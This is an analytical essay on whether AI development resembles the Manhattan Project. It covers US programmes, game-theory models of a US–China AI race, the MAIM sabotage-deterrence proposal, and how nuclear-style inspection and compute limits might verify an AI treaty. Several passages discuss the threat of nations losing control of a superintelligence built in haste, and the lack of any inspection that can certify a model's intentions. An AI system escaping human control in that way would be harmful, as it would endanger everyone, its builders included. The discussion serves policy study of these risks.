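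The idea gained official support in November 2024. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but also said AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. It recommended multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, for their supplies. Groves had similarly secured top priority for scarce materials in 1942.

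Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He added that China was "racing towards AGI", according to the report carried by ThePrint.

Aschenbrenner and the commission both assume that the first country to build such AI would gain a decisive advantage and that China is determined to get it. The case for racing also assumes that no agreement could reliably keep both countries from building it. If one could, both countries could hold back, which would be cheaper and probably safer.

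### What the US government has set up

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has repeatedly compared AI development to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 he visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, for a session between more than 1,000 of his department's scientists and OpenAI employees. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025).

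That April Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" in the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). The department was asking companies how they might build data centres and power plants on its land, and hoped to have some running by the end of 2027. He used the phrase again in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*.

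A later programme, the Genesis Mission, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by using AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers. The Department of Energy quotes Wright comparing it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo missions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes a strategy to create an "AI-first" fighting force, which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced in January 2026. The strategy would give three million military and civilian staff access to AI companies' models.

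None of these programmes is the one the commission recommended. The Manhattan Project paid for its plants and decided what they would make. The Energy Department's programmes supply land and power, or apply AI to scientific research, while private companies still design and own the frontier models. Those companies and their investors pay for most of the computing. Ferguson cites estimates of between $4 trillion and $9 trillion in capital spending over five years.

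The government had also taken little control of the companies by the middle of 2026. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asked some of them to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. The federal centre for AI standards had a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a leading company pays one senior researcher. Officials have so far invoked the Manhattan Project more than they have copied its methods, though Aschenbrenner's forecast may still come true, since he allowed until 2028.

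### How decisive was the bomb?

The Manhattan Project is awkward evidence that the first state to build advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet it could not make Stalin accept the Baruch Plan or stop him from building a bomb. The commission's own chapter mentions Project 596, which gave China a bomb in 1964, in a history of Chinese efforts often driven by fear of domination by technologically superior powers. The American lead probably gave both countries a reason to hurry.

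Supporters of a race can answer that superintelligence would be far more useful than the handful of bombs the United States had in 1946. It could design new weapons quickly, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If he is right, the winner could gain much more than the United States did in 1945. But this argument depends on a forecast about AI rather than on the precedent of the bomb.

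So far, leads in AI have been short. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in software running much of the internet, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company expected rivals and freely available models to match it within 6 to 18 months. Ferguson also points out that American forces, with AI helping to choose targets, struck more than 2,000 sites in Iran in four days but had no effective response when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. He suspects that reports exaggerated AI's role. Both cases suggest that a large technical lead can be hard to turn into control over another country, though neither is strong evidence about superintelligence.

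The commission had little evidence of a determined rival when it made its recommendation. Its key findings describe Chinese work on drones, military decision-making and advanced chips, and say that the United States led in AI models and total computing power. They do not mention a Chinese programme to build AGI. China was plainly trying to catch up, but that does not amount to a government crash programme. In the 1940s, the United States spent most of the bomb's budget racing a German effort that had already shrunk. It could make a similar mistake about China, and start a race by assuming that one is already under way.

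Government control would not necessarily protect the lead either. The Manhattan Project had military security, and its secrets still reached the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner may be right that companies need the government's help to keep out Chinese spies, but the precedent gives little reason to think that help would be enough.

His offer to other countries has a similar problem. Many governments agreed under the NPT to do without the bomb, but China joined only in 1992, long after it had tested one. If an agreement reserved superintelligence for an American-led alliance, China would have to accept what it refused in the nuclear case.

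### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions, which make a race look necessary, also imply that it would be extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. A country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger opponent, so a decisive advantage would have to include a way to defeat the other side's nuclear forces. China and Russia would then have good reason to stop an American project before it was finished. They could strike data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping the war would stay limited.

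Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but the enormous data centres it needed would be very difficult to conceal. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and neither country would have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use to work on safety.

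If Chinese spies could steal American research on advanced AI, the United States would lose its lead. If the research stayed secret, China would have more reason to attack.

A race would also make loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement in AI, because gradual improvement would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement leaves little time to check that methods for controlling one system still work on a much more capable one. Competition would also tempt each country to move researchers from safety to capability. If nobody could stop a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces, the country that built it would be in danger along with everyone else.

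Even a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted could destroy democracy in the country that built it. The company, official or agency that controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. Aschenbrenner shares part of this fear and warns that a chief executive could use superintelligence to stage a coup. He would rather rely on elected government and on generals who refuse illegal orders, which have so far kept the American armed forces in check. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project built quickly and in secret would escape much of that oversight, leaving democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people.

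Some of these dangers are more likely than others to change a government's mind. The leaders who decide whether to race would gain power from winning, so some might not see concentrated power as a danger. The risk of war is uncertain. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries falling behind in AI regularly attacked the country in the lead. The Allies sabotaged Germany's nuclear programme, but they were already at war with Germany. No great power has attacked another's nuclear programme since 1945, though some American generals wanted to strike the Soviet one in the late 1940s. Rivals might also hesitate to attack over AI, unless they were convinced that the leading country was about to become unbeatable.

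The argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone might want the United States to stay ahead in AI generally, as it has tried to do in other technologies, without expecting to leave China defenceless. Katzke and Futerman don't object to this. They think a country can keep a broad technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### A simple model of the race

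Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could decide to build something it fears. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead. China could reason in the same way, and both would then take a risk that neither wanted.

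Game theorists often describe arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Here is an example with two countries, A and B. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races, B does the same, and they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

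Now suppose that any racing, by one country or both, has a chance *r* of ending in a disaster worth −10 to each of them. Racing alone is then worth

4(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 4 − 14*r*

This is less than 3 when *r* is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent. Above that level, the best reply to a country that holds back is to hold back too.

A country whose rival is already racing still does better to race, despite the danger. Racing is worth 1 − 11*r*, while holding back is worth −10*r* because the disaster may happen even if the country holds back. Racing is therefore better by 1 − *r*, which is positive unless disaster is certain.

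Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and each country would prefer restraint if it could be sure of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. A country that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *q* should hold back itself if

*q* > (1 − *r*) / 13*r*

The table shows how much confidence this requires. Its last column changes the payoff for falling behind from 0 to −10, making it as bad as the disaster.

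| Chance of disaster (*r*) | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed | Confidence needed if falling behind costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | None is enough | None is enough |
| 10% | 2.6 | 69% | 96% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 23% | 77% |
| 50% | −3.0 | 8% | 48% |

Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect, because both countries would have so much to lose from a race. Their illustrative payoffs support this. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a race is worth 1 to each, and a country that races alone gets 2 while the other gets nothing. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

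But they assume that a country loses little by holding back alone, since it scores 0 and would have scored only 1 by joining the race. This fits poorly with their description of governments that treat being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If being left behind scored −10 instead of 0, the confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back would rise from 11 to 58 per cent. An agreement might still be possible, but each country would need much better evidence that the other was keeping it. The calculation doesn't show whether inspectors could supply that evidence.

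The 7 per cent threshold also depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, *r* would have to exceed 35 per cent before a country held back. If the disaster were worth −100, which seems more reasonable for human extinction, a risk of about 1 per cent would be enough to make a country hold back. The model provides no way to tell which payoffs are right, so people who disagree about racing may be assuming different ones.

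What each country believes about the risk matters as much as the risk itself. Suppose American leaders put *r* at 20 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at 5 per cent. China would race even if it knew that the United States was holding back, because it would expect a payoff of 3.3 instead of 3. If American leaders understood this, they would race too, even though by their own estimate the race was worth −1.2 to them. To avoid a race, both governments therefore have to be convinced of the danger, and each has to know that the other is convinced.

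Aschenbrenner could object that *r* depends on who is racing. A careful country with a clear lead might face a risk of only 5 per cent, while two countries racing close together might face 25 per cent. With those figures, the United States would want to race alone. But China could work this out too, and would have no reason to trust an American promise to hold back.

Countries can also be led to hold back if racing is more dangerous when two of them do it. Suppose one country racing alone creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and a second racer raises it above about 18 per cent. Each country then does best by staying out, whatever the other does, because joining would add more danger than it was worth. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.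 Whether it would do so in practice depends on how much a second competitor adds to the risk, which nobody has measured.

### Who chooses to race, and who pays?

The model treats each country as one person making one decision, but real races involve many decisions by companies, investors and officials. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the race results from choices. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats competition as inevitable, but it isn't enough by itself to determine what a government should do while its rival keeps choosing to race.

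The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the Manhattan Project is the wrong comparison for AI because the "political economy" is different. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), a newsletter that quotes his October column in the Financial Times, he argues that scientists and soldiers built the bomb with public money, whereas "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" are driving AI. He repeats a colleague's observation that the American government could have stopped the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash.

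In the model, if a crash reduced the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 1/7 instead of 1/14 before a country held back. By Ferguson's figures, investors who put $9 trillion into AI and wanted a 10 per cent return would need profits of $900 billion a year, which he says would require about $2.7 trillion in revenue. A government that told the companies to slow down would threaten those returns, and with them the savings of many voters.

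Tooze slightly overstates the contrast. Money also kept the Manhattan Project going. Byrnes, for instance, worried about what Congress would say if $2 billion produced nothing. But only the government stood to be embarrassed, and it could have cancelled the project without asking shareholders. Tooze's point also weakens the national security case for racing, because some of the pressure to build AI quickly comes from investors and would continue even if China stopped racing.

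Tooze also distrusts the comparison because it is comforting. People who invoke the nuclear arms race know that the world survived it, and he thinks they tacitly assume AI will turn out well too. The Manhattan Project is especially easy to remember as an adventure because accounts of it often end before Hiroshima. His warning applies to Aschenbrenner, who ends by inviting his friends to meet him in the desert, but less so to Katzke and Futerman, who use the same history to describe how a race could end in war.

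### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also think rivals would try to stop an AI Manhattan Project, but they argue that this could create stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

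Under MAIM, each superpower watches the others' most advanced AI projects and disables any that seems close to giving its owner lasting dominance. It might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and bomb the building as a last resort. Governments that expect this have little reason to seek dominance, because a rival would probably disable their project before it succeeded.

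Katzke and Futerman had described much the same threat three months earlier, as the first danger of a race. They agree with Hendrycks and colleagues about how a rival would probably react, but the two groups disagree about whether governments could make that reaction predictable enough to prevent a race without starting a war.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so each country needs weapons that can survive a first strike. In a joint statement in 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union gave priority to such weapons, because a country that is sure it can retaliate has no need to fire first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, which works only while data centres remain easy to damage. If a country protected its chips by moving them underground or spreading them over hundreds of sites, deterrence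 would weaken. Rivals who saw this coming might attack early, while they still could.

Rivals would also have to decide when to act. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a training run that might produce superintelligence could look from outside like one for an ordinary commercial model. Rivals who wait for certainty may act too late, and those who don't may attack a harmless project. Software improvements are harder to see than new buildings. In April 2025 David Abecassis of MIRI published a list of changes that MAIM would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence.

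The model of the race can show when a threat of sabotage is believable. If the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, each country would normally race. Suppose that sabotage always works and leaves each country with 2, but has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war worth −10 to each. Sabotage is then worth 0.8 to the attacker, more than the 0.45 it would get by joining the race. The other country, expecting sabotage, does better to hold back and get 3. But if the chance of war is above about 13 per cent, the threatened country would rather race than attack, so the threat is no longer believable. MAIM therefore requires attacks that reliably stop a project and rarely lead to war.

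In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in reply to critics that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think governments would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that it is therefore better to make the threats orderly. The original paper proposes, for example, building data centres far from cities and stating in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

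This is a good answer to people who think MAIM would create a new danger. It is a weaker answer to people who doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a government determined to stop its rival can still fail to notice the right project in time.

The closest nuclear precedents for MAIM since 1945 are attacks on weaker countries. Iraq's programme grew in secret after the Israeli air strike of 1981, and inspectors lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium after the bombing of 2025. Neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States, China and Russia can. These cases don't rule MAIM out, but they suggest that sabotage may lead a country to hide its project instead of stopping it.

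### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson thinks the danger of a pre-emptive move is serious and wants the superpowers to negotiate before one happens. He compares the American lead in models such as Mythos to the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. He argues that Chinese leaders have good reason to fear what the United States might do with that lead, especially when officials in Washington say they want global dominance in AI.

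China's most obvious move would be against Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Ferguson describes a scenario in which China, without invading, claims the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dares the United States to resist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

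Ferguson proposes a new détente based on AI arms control, modelled on the limits the United States and the Soviet Union sought on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. He also expects it to help at home. He compares the leading AI companies to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market with nobody to restrain them, and thinks less rivalry with China would give them less reason to behave that way.

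Ferguson's two nuclear comparisons support different conclusions, however. During the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the superpowers failed to agree on nuclear controls. Détente came later, when each could destroy the other, and they signed SALT I only after the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. If the United States now has a similar monopoly in AI, the nuclear record suggests that it will be reluctant to give up its lead and that China will refuse to make that lead permanent. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urges American policymakers to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese leaders could see this as an attempt to preserve an American advantage, much as Stalin's government saw the Baruch Plan.

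AI may still give the leading country a reason for restraint that the United States lacked in 1946. American bombs threatened other countries, and Truman did not have to worry that they would act on their own. A government that thought it might lose control of its own superintelligence would have something to gain from an agreement even while it was ahead.

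## Could AI be inspected and rationed as nuclear material is?

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would need a way to check each other's compliance. Supporters of such an agreement often propose an "IAEA for AI". This would work only if AI depends on something as scarce and as easy to count as uranium or plutonium, and compute is the best candidate.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In June 2025 the IAEA (2025) had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states.

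According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021), a government begins by declaring how much material it has, where it keeps it and how it has designed its nuclear plants. It then reports every import, export and change in stock. Inspectors audit these reports much as an accountant audits a warehouse. For each plant, they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

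The answer should be zero, but nobody can measure plutonium perfectly. A plant that handled 5,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could be out by 50 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore also fit seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, install cameras that run between visits, and take swabs that can detect traces of secret enrichment. The IAEA's *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* lists 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras. The IAEA says inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

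How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much material before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month, or 3 months if it is in used fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month, or 3 months if it is in used fuel |
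| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |

These figures are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that they allow for manufacturing losses, so they are higher than the minimum a bomb could contain. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium plants about twice as often, and its members have long been reluctant to pay for more inspections.

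Accounting cannot detect material that a government never declared, which is how Iraq hid its enrichment programme until 1991. The IAEA now assesses each country as a whole, comparing its declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, inspectors can also follow up signs of undeclared work. In 2019 the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 69 countries was in peaceful use.

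Inspectors still need governments to let them in. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that, without new declarations and access to the affected sites, it could not rule out that someone had diverted material from them. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

The IAEA cannot punish violations itself. Its board reports them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same powers could therefore expose a dangerous project in either country but could not stop it.

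### What the NPT trades

Countries that give up the bomb get two things in return. The treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and encourages the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. All members, including those with nuclear weapons, also promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The five recognised nuclear states keep their weapons in the meantime, and let IAEA inspectors in only at the places they choose to offer.

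The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are both among those five. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that the IAEA mostly monitors regional powers and that great powers have not accepted anything so invasive. This is true of their nuclear industries as a whole, but from the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile bases and a few factories. Those inspectors counted and measured particular weapons and did not audit everything the host country made.

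### Chips in place of uranium

Some proposals copy the NPT's bargain quite closely. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, suggests an alliance led by the United States and other democracies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes and share its benefits, especially with poorer countries. They would also keep advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing from non-members. The name comes from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA.

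Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would assess the largest training runs before they began. An International AI Agency would bring their rules into line and monitor them, while also promoting research and access to AI, just as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips, and each chip would have a unique identity in a registry. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs together, in a joint project with companies.

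Access to chips is a strong inducement because few companies make them. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

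| Nuclear safeguards | Proposed equivalent for AI | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Most uses of the chips are harmless |
| Significant quantity | Limit on the operations used in training | Better methods keep reducing the number needed |
| Declarations and accounting | Registry of chips and data centres | Companies have already sold millions of unregistered chips |
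| Seals and cameras | Cameras, and devices on or beside the chips | Nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined state |
| Inspections | Visits to data centres | A chip looks the same whatever it is computing |
| Help with nuclear power | Access to chips, models or money | A country could take the help and then leave |

India showed the danger in the last row when it made its first bomb with plutonium from a Canadian reactor. O'Keefe worries that a country could similarly leave the alliance and keep the chips. Unlike Canada, though, AI suppliers can let a country use models that run in somebody else's data centre and cut off access if it breaks the rules. But the country would then depend on its suppliers, and might prefer a less restrictive offer from China.

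China is harder to fit into the alliance. It already trains frontier models and is building its own chip industry, so it has less to gain from an agreement that offers foreign chips in return for restraint. O'Keefe leaves open whether it could join. If it stayed out, the alliance would be close to an extension of existing American export controls, and China would have good reason to see it that way.

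### A treaty that would bind the leaders

Researchers at MIRI want the United States and China to stop as well. The treaty they drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would last until people could build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades.

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Several existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing AI, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.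 A council led by the United States and China would run the system, and members could impose sanctions or, if those failed, disrupt a project themselves.

Unlike the NPT, the treaty would not let the leading countries keep what everyone else gives up. This makes it fairer, and possibly easier for China to accept than O'Keefe's alliance. But it would also require much more of the great powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They think the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent is non-proliferation combined with rules on use, which would leave the leading countries free to go on developing AI.

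Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the idea of an international monopoly, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed for atomic energy in the 1940s. If one body did all the most advanced AI work, monitoring could be less invasive, but each country would lose some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

Scher and colleagues admit the political will for their treaty does not exist. They argue it could appear if leaders believed that there was even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and that neither the United States nor China could solve the problem alone. They estimate that the United States might be able to pause for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their case therefore depends on governments fearing their own AI as well as their rivals'.

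### A limit that has to keep falling

A compute limit is meant to do for AI what the significant quantity does for plutonium. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, the size at which an American order of 2023, since revoked, made developers report their runs. An H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is therefore

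10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 study's estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the developer would need a ninth as many chips after two years, or about 3,200. This figure depends heavily on the rate, and would be 7,200 if the number of operations only halved each year and under 1,200 if it fell by four-fifths.

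Newer chips reduce the number needed further. Nvidia's B200 can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the lower precision that developers now often use. If developers get half of that in practice, as Scher and colleagues assume when estimating costs, about 5,100 chips would be enough for the original run, and about 570 would be enough two years later.

Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. The IAEA's significant quantities for enriched uranium have not changed since 1980. For plutonium, the stricter American figure is half the IAEA's 8 kilograms. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell as fast as the computing needed for an AI model, those 8 kilograms would become 0.9 kilograms in two years. By Moore's reasoning, inspectors who now aim to detect a diversion within a month would then have about three days.

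The table applies the threefold rate to the range of limits in four proposed bans. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare these bans in *How to Catch a GPU* and estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tries to hide it.

| Operations in the training run | H100s needed for 100 days | H100s needed for the same ability two years later | Could satellites find the site? |
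|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 32 | No |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 320 | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 3,200 | At first, but probably not two years later |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 32,000 | Yes |

The largest training runs are therefore the easiest to monitor, but a limit set at that size would allow models much more capable than those of 2025. MIRI's limit is low enough to stop progress but far too low for satellites to enforce, so its treaty controls such small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress at threefold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under seven months.

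Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty must also restrict research, because a single discovery can greatly increase efficiency with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

Checking what researchers are working on is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so monitoring chips would help too. But it also predicts that AI systems will take over much of this research. Interviews would then reveal less, and inspectors would have to rely more on monitoring chips, which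 is also becoming less reliable.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

Arms control requires inspections that can catch cheating without exposing too much else. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that whether this is possible for a given technology depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and businesses use it.

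| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement is possible if inspections are limited or unnecessary |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: countries need close inspection but can tolerate it | Satellites and cyber weapons: agreement is very unlikely |

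An enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use NPT inspections to steal industrial secrets. They did not raise wider military dangers, and West Germany eventually joined the treaty.

Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s went much worse. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that could visit satellites might also attack them. The Americans refused, but could not suggest a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban and that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems.

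Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult as satellites. This is convincing for rules about how armies use AI, because an army might use the same model to plan deliveries or air strikes. A limit on training avoids part of the problem because it applies to every large run, so inspectors do not need to know what the model is for. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would likewise have made every uranium refinery outside the Authority illegal, whatever its purpose.

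Inspections could still expose secrets. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) places the monitoring of training compute somewhere between that of silo-based missiles and that of biotechnology. Data centres are large and fixed, like missile silos, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors could so learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or how a company organises its most valuable work.

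Daley worries that better monitoring could make agreement less likely. Analysts with powerful AI could infer more secrets from the same records, so countries would hand over less. Their rivals would then be less sure they were complying, and would demand more access. Opponents of an agreement could encourage this by treating every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it. Daley points out that when Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed over the number of inspections for a complete test ban, both leaders' figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not figures from seismologists. Governments would have to make similar judgements about AI.

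### What inspectors could check today

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with sales records if a government declares the site and lets them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes cheaper checks on exported chips, such as inspecting a data centre by video or asking whether the size of an order fits the buyer's business. These checks could also serve as a trial for a later treaty.

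Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could ask a developer to keep records of a training run and then repeat parts of it to see whether the results match. They could also measure a cluster's power use and network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world. The fingerprints would be evidence of what the cluster had done, but inspectors would still need other methods to tell whether it had complied.

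Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control known data centres even with imperfect methods, because they could switch off the power as a last resort. They are probably right about the engineering, but a country that had to shut down valuable data centres whenever the evidence was unclear might soon want to leave the treaty. Better ways to check particular computations would make an agreement easier to keep and more reliable.

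No inspection can yet establish that a model is safe. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring neutrons from its warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for finding a dangerous ability or intention in a model. A treaty could limit how much computing went into a model, but inspectors could not reliably certify that the model was safe.

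Mauricio Baker makes the most optimistic comparison with nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems, such as safeguards with the Additional Protocol, have had no known major failures. Governments also accepted intrusions that had once seemed impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA spent about €148 million on verification in 2020 and had around 270 inspectors.

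This record is encouraging, but few attempts to cheat the strongest systems are known, and successful cheating might never have come to light. Baker's optimism also depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a limited system that they could expand later. The engineering is unfinished, and Daley still regards it as conjecture that inspectors could verify compliance without revealing a country's secrets to a hostile state that was trying to learn them.

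Baker's second recommendation fits nuclear history well. Inspectors began with research reactors before they covered whole countries, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their treaty in stages. But nuclear inspection took decades to develop, while the computing needed to train a given AI model may fall by a factor of nine in two years.

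### Chips that nobody has declared

A treaty could track new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them. Only three, for instance, make the specialised memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would remain feasible for some years, because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complicated to build in secret.

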